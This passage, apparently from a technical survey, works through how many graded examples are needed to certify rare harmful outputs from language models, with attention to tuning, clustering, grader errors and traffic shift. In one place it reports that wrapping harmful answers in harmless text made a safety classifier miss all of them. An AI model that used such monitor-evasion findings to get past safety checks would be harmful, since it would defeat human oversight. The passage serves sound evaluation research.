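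The L-statistics method's coverage was below 90% on all three tasks, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the method fails when calibration sets are small. But most of the shortfall comes from how they measured coverage. The method bounds the population CVaR, and they compared the bound with the CVaR of 500 test examples, which has its own random error. This error adds 40% to the variance, so a bound that covered the population CVaR in exactly 90% of draws would cover the test-set CVaR in only about 86%. That leaves about two percentage points of the shortfall to attribute to the normal approximation.

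The baseline's formula may also have put it at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues print a general expression for the standard error that omits the gaps between the sorted losses, although their special formula for CVaR includes them. Without the gaps, the standard error doesn't depend on the losses. Shi and colleagues reproduce the general expression when they describe the baseline. If their code follows it, the margin with 200 examples at β = 0.8 is always about 0.02, which is too small when the tail losses vary widely. The clean-sample example is stronger evidence against using the approximation in the far tail than this experiment, where 40 losses were expected in the tail.

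### A gap in the proof of the occupancy bound

The result about the counts holds on average over draws of both the calibration set and the test set. An evaluator has only one calibration set, and given that set, the counts are not equally likely. A wide gap between two neighbouring calibration losses usually contains more test losses than a narrow one.

The proof that the bound is valid (Theorem 3.2 in the paper) ranks all possible sets of counts by the risk they lead to, then treats the rank of the actual counts as uniform. This step requires the ranking to be the same for every calibration set, but it usually varies because it depends on the calibration losses, which also determine how likely each set of counts is. The proof does not account for this dependence.

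A case with two calibration losses and two test losses is small enough to check by hand. Let the losses be uniform between 0 and 1 and the risk be the average, which is CVaR at β = 0. There are six possible sets of counts, and two of them can change places in the ranking. In one, both test losses fall between the calibration losses. In the other, one test loss falls below both calibration losses and one falls above both.

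| Calibration losses | Both between: risk | Both between: probability | Either side: risk | Either side: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 64% | 0.55 | 2% |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 4% | 0.55 | 14% |

In both rows, the higher-risk outcome is also more probable. Averaged over all calibration draws, the actual outcome has the fourth-lowest risk in 27% of cases and the third-lowest in 6%, but the proof requires 17% for each. The actual outcome is among the lowest three in 40% of cases, but the proof requires 50%.

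The bound itself still holds in this test. At 50% confidence, it covers the true average of the two test losses in 62.5% of draws, because moving every test loss to the top of its bin adds enough slack to compensate. Coverage in the experiments was also above the nominal level. The theorem may well be true, but the published proof does not establish it for CVaR. The proof does work for a single quantile, because the sets of counts are then in the same order for every calibration set.

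A smaller mismatch is that the theorem is about the risk of the whole population, while the proof covers the risk of the test set. Shi and colleagues handle the population in an appendix by letting m go to infinity, which turns the random counts into the gaps between n sorted uniform random numbers. The formula there puts each test loss at the bottom edge of its bin, but the main text uses the top edge. The top edge must be the intended one, because the bottom edge would give a clean sample a bound of zero, which the floor rules out. With the top edge, the bound for a clean sample is exactly the floor, B(1 − δ^(1/n))/ε.

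### The bound on the mean, and a way to use it for CVaR

For the plain average, this limiting version of the occupancy method is older than the paper. Learned-Miller and Thomas proposed it in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019), the same year as their CVaR inequalities. They pair the sorted losses with n sorted uniform random numbers, which stand in for the unknown values of F at those losses. For each draw, they calculate the largest mean that the pairs allow, and the bound is the 95th percentile of these means. After publication they learned that Gaffke had done similar work in 2005.

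They conjectured that the bound is valid for every bounded distribution and supported this with simulations, but proved it only for losses that take two values, one of them the maximum. They thought these distributions were the most likely to break the bound, because a sample can easily miss the higher value. For example, if a loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, four draws are all zero 6.25% of the time, so a 95% bound has to be above 0.5 after four zeros.

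If the ranking argument of Shi and colleagues worked in general, it would prove this conjecture in a few lines. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) credits the published proof to Vlassis and Thomas (2026), and shows that Gaffke's bound is the same as that of Learned-Miller and Thomas. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (2026), from the same month, still describes Gaffke's bound as unproven, perhaps because its authors had not seen the new result.

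A proof for the mean does not carry over directly to the occupancy bound on CVaR, but it does support a slightly higher bound. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + (average of the excess over t) / ε

Here the excess is zero for losses below t. CVaR is the smallest of these values, so each is an upper bound on it. An evaluator can fix t before grading and apply the Learned-Miller and Thomas bound to the average excess, which lies between 0 and B − t. This gives a bound on CVaR that is valid at any n if the proof for the mean is correct. With t = 0 and a clean sample, the result equals the floor, so the floor can't be raised. The limiting occupancy bound is never higher than this one for any t, so a complete proof for it would be an improvement, though possibly a small one.

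The threshold should be close to the true quantile. If it is much too low, ordinary losses enter the excess and dividing by ε magnifies them. An evaluator who tries several thresholds and keeps the best result has to divide δ among them.

For the chatbot in the running example, suppose the evaluator fixed t at 0.6 and eleven of the 1,000 answers scored above it. The next table compares the methods on this sample and on a sample of 10,000 answers with the same proportion at each score.

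| Bound on CVaR at β = 0.99, 95% confidence | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate, no guarantee | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Normal approximation, valid only as n grows | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Fixed threshold t = 0.6 with the bound on the mean | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Brown's margin | 1 (trivial) | 1 (trivial) |
| DKW band | 1 (trivial) | 1 (trivial) |

With 1,000 answers, the fixed-threshold bound lies most of the way from the estimate to the top of the scale, and the evaluator can conclude only that the worst 1% of answers average 0.93 or lower. With 10,000 answers, the bound is within 0.04 of the estimate. Brown's margin and the DKW band give no useful bound for this chatbot at either size.

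## Why a set of n examples often counts for fewer

The minimum of 299 examples for the 0.99 quantile applies to one finished system, tested on independent draws from its future traffic and graded without mistakes. Evaluations often depart from these conditions. Developers tune the system on the calibration set, evaluators collect many answers per prompt or use another model as the grader, and users ask different questions after release. Most of these departures raise the number of examples required, sometimes more than tenfold.

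### Tuning on the calibration set

If a developer has 1,000 candidate settings for the chatbot, all with a failure rate slightly above 1%, about 50 will pass a zero-failure test of 299 answers, and the certificate for each of those 50 will be false.

The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing δ equally among the m settings. The chance that at least one of the m bounds is false is then at most δ, the sum of their separate chances, even if the settings' results depend on each other. The feasibility limit becomes ln(m/δ) / ln(1/β).

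| Candidate settings | Smallest n at β = 0.99 | Smallest n at β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 528 | 5,296 |
| 100 | 757 | 7,598 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 9,899 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates m adds only 229 examples to the required set size at β = 0.99, because that size grows with the logarithm of m. If the set is fixed at 1,000 examples, the bound becomes looser instead. The bound on the 0.99 quantile is the fifth-highest loss when there is one system, but the highest loss for each system when there are 1,000 candidates.

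If every setting produces its own answers, the number of answers to grade grows much faster than n, since 1,000 settings and 986 questions make 986,000 answers. The developer could instead choose a setting on a separate tuning set and then calibrate only that setting, with no correction, on 299 fresh examples. At β = 0.99, this uses fewer examples than Bonferroni over 1,000 settings as long as the tuning set has fewer than 687.

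### When a search needs no correction

Testing the settings in a fixed order avoids the correction. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure called fixed sequence testing. The developer orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, most promising first, then tests each at the full δ and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if the first bad setting in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. So 299 examples are enough for any number of settings. But if the first setting in the order fails, the procedure certifies nothing.

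A developer who is unsure of the testing order can start from several places and divide δ among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest about 20 starting points. At β = 0.99, this would require 597 examples, compared with 986 for a full correction over 1,000 settings.

The correction is also unnecessary when the loss is monotone in the setting, meaning that a stricter setting never increases the loss on any case. For example, a filter might block every answer whose automatic harm score is above a cut-off, and a blocked answer counts as zero loss. Lowering the cut-off can only block more answers, so it never increases the loss. The developer starts from the strictest cut-off and relaxes it as long as the bound stays under the target.

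The true risk reaches the target at some setting on the scale. The developer can go past that setting only if the bound there is too low, and any single bound is too low with probability at most δ. Bates and colleagues prove this for any monotone risk with a valid bound at each setting, so the result covers loss quantiles and CVaR as well as averages.

The error rate among the answers a filter lets through can easily fail to be monotone. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a filter that blocks 500 correct answers and no wrong ones raises the error rate among the rest from 1% to 2%. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) control this rate in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Their method lets a model decline questions when its confidence is low. It tries 100 confidence cut-offs and takes the loosest one whose error bound is low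 enough. They divide δ among groups of questions but not among the cut-offs. Skipping the second division would require a monotone error rate, so their proof does not establish the stated confidence.

Some methods handle non-monotone losses, but they control the loss averaged over calibration draws. The guarantee in Angelopoulos's *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) weakens if adding or removing one example can change the chosen setting's risk a lot. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the excess risk from searching a grid grows with the logarithm of the grid's size, as the Bonferroni penalty does.

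### A minimum for every group

A bound that holds for all traffic may not hold for a small group within it. Suppose 5% of the chatbot's questions are in Spanish, and the evaluator wants to bound the 0.99 quantile for those questions alone. The evaluator then needs 299 Spanish answers. A random sample must have 5,980 answers to contain that many on average, and about 6,550 to contain at least that many with 95% probability. If the evaluator wants the same bound for each of several groups, the rarest group determines how large the random sample must be.

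Drawing from each group separately takes fewer answers. Ten groups need 299 each, or 2,990 in total. If the evaluator wants all ten bounds to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, each group needs 528, or 5,280 in total.

Weaker guarantees also require a minimum number of examples per group. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows that when a method uses only each group's own data, every group needs the conformal minimum, which is 99 examples for a failure rate of 1%. Pooling data across groups can avoid this minimum, but only by relying on some similarity between the groups.

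Overlapping groups can multiply the number of examples needed. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user is a minor or the question is medical, divide the traffic into as many as 1,024 combinations. At 299 examples each, that is 306,176. An evaluator who wants only one bound per attribute needs 528 examples with each attribute, and one example can count towards several attributes.

Some published minimum group sizes are too low for certification. Salem and colleagues include every group with at least 30 calibration examples. With five groups, δ = 0.05 and an error limit of 10%, a group of 30 can't pass even with no errors, because the upper bound on its error rate is 14%. It needs at least 44 examples, all of them questions the model chose to answer.

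### Twenty answers to one prompt

An evaluator who collects 20 answers to each of 50 prompts has 1,000 graded answers but only 50 independent draws from the traffic. If some prompts always make the chatbot fail and the others never do, the 19 extra answers to each prompt add no information. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)^50, where p is the overall failure rate.

The worst case is a chatbot that, on each prompt, either always fails or never fails. If the chatbot fails on a given prompt with probability P, then 20 answers to it are all clean with probability (1 − P)^20, which is at most 1 − P. Averaged over prompts, the chance that all 20 answers are clean is therefore at most 1 − p, where p is the overall failure rate. So an evaluator can always get a valid bound by setting n to the number of prompts. For 50 clean prompts, the bound on the failure rate is 5.8%, compared with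 0.30% for 1,000 independent clean answers.

The usual correction is milder. It uses the *intraclass correlation* ρ, which is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they always get the same result. With r answers per prompt, the variance of the average score is 1 + (r − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. This factor is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Kish's work on survey sampling. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect.

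*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, reports a ρ of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers counted as 407 independent ones. The next table applies that ρ to four ways of collecting 1,000 clean answers.

| Design | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.258 | 95% bound on the failure rate | Bound with no assumption about ρ |
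|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 200 prompts, 5 answers each | 492 | 0.61% | 1.49% |
| 100 prompts, 10 answers each | 301 | 0.99% | 2.95% |
| 50 prompts, 20 answers each | 169 | 1.75% | 5.82% |

Kaur warns that the design effect corrects a variance, and that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a heuristic. For a clean sample, the heuristic is close to a proven bound if ρ is known. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the chance of at least one failure among a prompt's r answers is at least rp / ((1 − p)D + rp), where D is the design effect. For 50 prompts with 20 answers each, this inequality gives an upper bound of 1.79% on the failure rate, compared with 1.75% from the heuristic.

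An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because it contains no failures to cluster. Kaur's template for reporting clean results includes either an estimate of ρ from the run or an upper limit on it. After a clean run, the evaluator can give only an upper limit based on other evidence, which might come from an older model or a milder kind of failure. Without such evidence, the number of prompts is the only safe n.

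Extra answers to the same prompt have limited value even when ρ is known, because a prompt can count for at most 1/ρ answers, or about four at ρ = 0.258. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a similar case in which the questions' difficulty is spread evenly. In that case, unlimited answers per question reduce the variance by at most two-thirds, so each question is worth at most three answers.

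Benchmark questions also come in clusters. Miller recalculated the uncertainty of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large, which is equivalent to having about 1,030 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 2,500 questions made by translating 250 mathematics problems into several languages, the standard error became 1.88 times as large, equivalent to about 710 independent questions. These figures are for average scores, and rare failures may cluster more or less than ordinary mistakes do.

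The corrected standard errors are also unreliable for small sets. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters, below which these standard errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals based on them fail in small evaluations with clustered questions.

A report can also mix prompts and responses as units. Kaur points to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which states that four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. The published numbers support a bound on the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but users receive single responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. When a human expert attacks the model, the unit is the whole attack, so a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, count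 as one trial.

### Graders that miss failures

Let s be the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of true failures it catches. Ignoring false alarms for now, the grader flags a random answer with probability sp, so it flags none of n answers with probability (1 − sp)^n. The rule of three then bounds sp by 3/n, so the bound on the true failure rate p is 3/(ns). If the grader catches half of the failures, the same bound requires twice as many answers.

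*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors of harmful output on 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful. Another model then rewrote the answers in a storytelling style. A human annotator gave the rewritten answers the same labels, but the share of harmful answers that the detectors missed changed. The last two columns show the smallest n that bounds the 0.99 quantile if people recheck every flagged answer to remove false alarms.

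| Grader | Missed, original style | Missed, storytelling | False alarms, original style | Smallest n, original style | Smallest n, storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 305 | 339 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 311 | 305 |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 339 | 467 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 598 | 998 |

Misses alone raise the minimum set size only modestly when the grader is good, but the evaluator has to know s, and 50 harmful answers are too few to estimate it precisely. WildGuard missed one of the 50, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. If the evaluator uses half of δ for a lower limit on s and the other half for the bound on the chatbot, the minimum rises from 305 examples to about 410.

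The larger risk is that s is different for the chatbot's own harmful answers. When Eiras and colleagues placed harmless text before and after each harmful answer, WildGuard missed all 50. If s is zero, clean results give no information about the failure rate, however many there are.

### Graders that raise false alarms

Each grader in the table flagged at least 10% of the harmless answers in the original style. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a chatbot that never fails has about a 4% chance of producing 30 answers without a flag and almost no chance of producing 299. For an even chance of 299 unflagged answers, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.23%.

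Evaluators can try to subtract the false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of f, the grader flags a share sp + f(1 − p) of answers. Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, (flagged share − f) / (s − f), which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f on a set that both people and the model have graded.

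This works for common events but not for a 1% tail. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the grader flags 10% of answers from a chatbot that never fails and 10.8% from one that fails 1% of the time. Even if the evaluator knew s and f exactly, they would have to run the grader on about 4,100 answers from a perfect chatbot for an even chance of ruling out the 1% rate. Estimating f to within 0.8 percentage points would take about 3,800 more harmless answers labelled by people. Having people grade 299 of the chatbot's answers instead would take far less labelling.

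*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the resulting blind spot. The researchers used a model with a false-alarm rate of 3.2% to detect similar comments by different reviewers, and they set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. Applied to harm, the same rule could report a true failure rate of 1% as zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the variance of the corrected estimate grows in proportion to 1/(s − f)², so a poor grader makes the estimate much noisier.

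An automatic grader's false alarms can outnumber real failures under attack. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that a grader had flagged after attempts to provoke harm. They found only 1,437 harmful, so 78% of the flags were false alarms. Four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average, but they were tested only on outputs that one grader had already flagged. Nobody labelled the unflagged outputs, so the data can't show how many harmful ones the first grader missed.

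Human graders make errors too. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 responses to attempts to provoke harm and agreed on 93.4% of them. Three language models agreed with the experts 88.5% to 97.1% of the time. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports 91% agreement between its authors and their automatic grader on 80 deliberately difficult cases. Agreement rates like these don't show whether a grader is good enough for the tail. If 1% of answers are harmful, a grader that never flags anything is right 99% of the time but has zero sensitivity.

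### Traffic that changes after the test

Suppose some cases are more common in deployment than in calibration, but none is more than w times as common. Failures can then be at most w times as common too, so a certified failure rate of 1% in calibration guarantees at most w% in deployment. Certifying 1% in deployment requires certifying 1%/w in calibration, which takes about w times as many examples.

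| Largest increase w | Smallest n for β = 0.99 in deployment | Failure rate certified by 1,000 clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 598 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1,497 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 2,995 | 3.0% |

The factor can't be smaller without further information, because the cases that become w times as common may be the ones that fail. The same argument applies to CVaR. At w = 2, the average loss over the worst 1% of deployment cases is at most the average over the worst 0.5% of the calibration distribution.

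A change in the mix of users is the easiest kind of shift to reason about. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.2% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones, and hard questions make up 10% of the calibration traffic. Its failure rate is 0.68%. If hard questions grow to 30% of the traffic, w is 3 and the failure rate rises to 1.64%, which is 2.4 times as high. An evaluator who has bounded each group separately doesn't need the factor of w, because an upper bound that holds in every group also holds for any mixture of them.

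Salem and colleagues measured the effect on multiple-choice questions with three small language models. When they changed the mix of groups, a single cut-off for all questions exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, group-specific cut-offs exceeded the limit in none of 500 trials for two of the models, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, the models either declined every question or still exceeded the limit somewhat.

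With prompts written to provoke harm, w may have no useful limit. Kaur compared two sets of such prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. These similarity scores do not give a value of w, and Kaur notes that the comparison covers ordinary use, not real attackers. If a kind of question is common in deployment but absent from the test, w is infinite, and the chatbot could fail on every such question even if it made no errors on the test.

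The corrections compound. Suppose an evaluator tests ten candidate prompts for the chatbot, uses a grader that catches 88% of failures, has people recheck the grader's flags, and allows for w = 2. To certify the 0.99 quantile in deployment, the evaluator must show with 99.5% confidence that the flagged share is below 1% × 0.88 / 2, or 0.44%. That takes 1,202 clean answers per candidate, each to a different question, about four times the 299 needed for one fixed system with a perfect grader and unchanged traffic.

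## Tail levels that AI calibration sets of typical size can certify

Three of five recent papers on language and vision models use 400 or fewer calibration examples, and the other two use 2,000 and 6,000. At 95% confidence, the highest loss quantile these sets can bound ranges from about 0.965 for the smallest to 0.9995 for the largest. That is enough for failures that happen in a few per cent of cases, but much rarer failures also matter for a service with millions of users.

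### Sizes in use, and who labels the examples

The smallest sets come from medicine. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) flags sentences in AI-written medical summaries that the source may not support, and sentences in the source that the summary may have wrongly left out. It calibrates on 86 to 350 documents from each of five collections, using labels from GPT-5. As a check, two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents (3,526 sentences).

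Clinicians' time is the obvious obstacle to larger sets. In a small trial of the tool, a clinician took about 11 minutes to review one document. At that pace, 299 documents would take 57 hours and 2,995 would take 570 hours. Running the models costs far less. The smaller one, which scores the sentences, costs about $0.87 per document on the longest records, or $2,600 for 2,995 such documents.

A guarantee calibrated on GPT-5's labels applies only to errors as GPT-5 labels them. Bedi and colleagues set a limit of 15% on the average share of omissions that the tool fails to flag. On transcripts of doctors' consultations, the tool missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 15 documents.

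Other researchers avoid labelling by using public data. Shi and colleagues calibrated on only 200 examples, but labelling costs did not force them to, since they had 798 labelled medical images, 2,000 photographs and 5,427 Reddit comments to draw on. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrates phishing and spam filters on 2,000 legitimate emails from public archives. Chen and colleagues used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters, because their method requires a score for every candidate response, and 6,000 prompts with up to 32 candidates each would have needed up to 192,000 ratings.

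*IntroConformal* (2026), a method for limiting false claims in a model's answers about images, uses 400 calibration prompts. It has up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, one for each claim that the model could make on those prompts. At 90% confidence, a 10% bound on the average share of false claims at one threshold rises to 17% if it must hold at every threshold.

The last column of the table gives the highest quantile that each set could bound for a single fixed system if the examples are independent and the labels are correct.

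| Work | Calibration set | Main target | Highest β with any bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | 86 to 350 documents | missed errors, 15% | 0.965 to 0.991 |
| Shi and colleagues | 200 images or comments | average loss in the worst 20% | 0.985 |
| *IntroConformal* | 400 prompts | false claims, 10% | 0.992 |
| Bista and colleagues | 2,000 emails | false alarms, 1% | 0.9985 |
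| Chen and colleagues | 6,000 prompts | average loss in the worst 10% to 50% | 0.9995 |

The calibration sets are more than large enough to certify all five targets. The rarest tail that any of these methods uses is 0.5%, the share of legitimate emails that Bista and colleagues allow their filter to block automatically.

The sets of harmful prompts that developers use to test whether a model will refuse are about as large. Kaur lists AdvBench with 520 prompts, HarmBench with 400 and StrongREJECT with 313. If a model refuses all 520 AdvBench prompts, and the prompts count as independent draws, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the model would comply with at most 0.57% of prompts of that kind, though this bound doesn't extend to ordinary traffic.

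### What each size can certify

The next table collects the 95%-confidence results from the sections on quantiles and CVaR. The third column expresses the highest certifiable level as the number of cases per million that may lie beyond the bound. The fourth gives the highest level at which the evaluator can expect ten calibration examples in the tail. The last two columns give, as a fraction of the maximum loss B, the lowest CVaR bound that any method can guarantee when every calibration loss is zero.

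| n | Highest β with any bound | Cases per million that may lie beyond it | Highest β with ten expected tail examples | CVaR floor at β = 0.9 | CVaR floor at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.970 | 29,500 | 0.90 | 0.30B | trivial |
| 200 | 0.985 | 14,900 | 0.95 | 0.15B | trivial |
| 500 | 0.994 | 6,000 | 0.98 | 0.06B | 0.60B |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.03B | 0.30B |
| 5,000 | 0.9994 | 600 | 0.998 | 0.006B | 0.06B |
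| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 300 | 0.999 | 0.003B | 0.03B |

With 100 examples, the highest loss is an upper bound for 97% of future cases. To avoid relying on a single example, the evaluator has to drop to about the 0.90 quantile, where the bound is the fifth-highest loss. Even if all 100 losses are zero, the worst 10% of cases could still average as much as 0.30 on the harm scale, and the evaluator cannot bound the average over the worst 1%. Doubling the set to 200 lowers the 0.30 to 0.15 but still gives no bound for the worst 1%.

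A set of 500 gives the first non-trivial bound on the worst 1% of answers, but a weak one. Even with 500 perfect scores, an evaluator can claim only that the worst 1% have an average loss of at most 0.60. With 1,000 perfect scores, the bound falls to 0.30. A set of 1,000 is also about the smallest that handles the 0.99 quantile comfortably, because it has ten expected examples in the tail.

Calibration sets of 5,000 and 10,000 can certify quantiles beyond 0.999. If all 10,000 answers are flawless, the CVaR (the average loss over the worst 1%) is at most 0.03. The CVaR bound is much higher when some answers fail, as they do for most systems.

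The n in this table counts only independent examples with reliable labels, so 1,000 answers to 50 prompts may belong above the first row.

### From a share of cases to a day's traffic

The chatbot's 1,000 graded answers can bound the loss on at most 99.7% of future answers. If it gives a million answers a day, up to 3,000 of them may have losses above the bound, and the calibration set puts no limit on how large those losses are. The true number may be much smaller, or zero, but 1,000 graded answers are too few to show that.

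*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by people at Anthropic, compares typical evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. For a model that gives a billion answers a day, a test of 1,000 answers with no failures is compatible with three million failures a day, and a test of 10,000 with no failures is compatible with 300,000.

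The rule of three also implies that an evaluator needs about 3N failure-free answers to show that a model will produce fewer than one failure on average in its next N answers. A developer who wanted this assurance for one day's traffic would first have to grade about three days' worth of answers without finding a failure.

A developer may accept 3,000 bad answers a day if they are merely rude. But Jones and colleagues point out that a single failure can be catastrophic when the answer explains how to make a dangerous chemical, so the relevant quantity there is the chance of at least one failure. A chatbot that fails on average once in a million answers has a 99.9% chance of no failures in a test of 1,000 answers, and a 63% chance of at least one in its first million answers after the test.

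The email filters are a milder case. Bista and colleagues describe a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-alarm rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts, and 1.5% sends about 750. Their method keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1% on average over calibration draws (a marginal guarantee), so one team's filter can exceed 1%.

How much worse depends on the size of the set. For continuous scores, a team that calibrates on 100 emails can be 95% sure only that its filter raises fewer than about 1,460 false alarms a day. With 1,000 emails the limit is about 775, and with 2,000 it is about 690. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate emails. In their experiments, the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.2 with 1,000. (They report 0.0 for 2,000, but their pool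 held only 2,000 emails, so every draw of that size was the same set.)

Aiming for a rarer tail can also make a system nearly useless. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated how suspicious each email was, it used only 11 different scores, so the filter had only a few possible cut-offs. With a false-alarm rate of 1% allowed, the filter caught 87.5% of the phishing and spam. At 0.5% it caught 72.9%, and at 0.1% it caught 4%. A larger calibration set would not have solved this, because the limit came from having so few different scores.

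### How far a clean result should move an evaluator

A confidence bound shows which failure rates a clean result makes implausible. In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur considers the same clean tests but calculates how strongly a clean result favours an acceptable failure rate over an unacceptable rate p. The acceptable rate is p/2 because, according to Kaur, a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim.

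The tool is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable one. For n clean answers it is

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

An evaluator multiplies their prior odds on the unacceptable rate by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For AdvBench's 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who began with even odds would still give the unacceptable rate a 43% probability after a perfect result.

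Kaur calculates how many clean answers each standard of evidence requires. The second row gives the feasibility limit for a quantile at 95% confidence, and the other rows use the likelihood ratio.

| Standard | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the unacceptable rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system at the unacceptable rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
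| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The two kinds of standard can lead to different conclusions from the same test. Suppose an evaluator thinks a chatbot's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, with equal probability, and the chatbot gives 299 clean answers. The evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. But the result shifts the odds toward 0.5% by a factor of only 4.5, so the probability that the rate is 1% is still 18%. A clean test distinguishes a rate of 1% from zero much better than from 0.5%.

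Unlike a confidence bound, Kaur's approach requires the evaluator to judge the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe, and how bad releasing an unsafe model is compared with delaying a safe one. If it is a hundred times as bad and the odds start even, the evaluator should release the model only after the odds have fallen by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean answers when the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. An evaluator who started with higher odds would need more.

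Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. If the failure rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000 answers, even 100,000 answers without a failure can't halve the odds. For harms rarer than that, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that chemical or biological misuse falls in this range, because nobody has measured those rates well.

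The limit's order of magnitude matters more than its exact value. Halving the odds is the weakest standard in the table. The limit is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ with the 95% standard and 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with a factor of 10. The budget of 100,000 is an assumption, and a developer with automatic graders might well exceed it. Each tenfold increase in the budget lowers the limit tenfold.

The limit also applies only to prompts that evaluators fix in advance. In a campaign, where an expert adapts to the model's replies, one attempt can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at p = 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns together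 cut the odds by less than a factor of nine. To estimate the real rates, a laboratory has to run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

In an audit of eight suites, Kaur uses only each suite's size and assumes harm rates based on published estimates. Seven of the suites have at least 299 prompts, enough to meet the 95% standard at a rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would show no failures 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT.

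Comparing two models takes more prompts than certifying one. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another fails half as often, a comparison on AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Two of the eight audited suites don't try to provoke harm. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and measures whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, has 2,100 multiple-choice questions about safety. Kaur acknowledges both mismatches, but the conclusion that current suites support every standard in the table at a 1% rate depends on the larger suites. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, falls short of the 915 needed.

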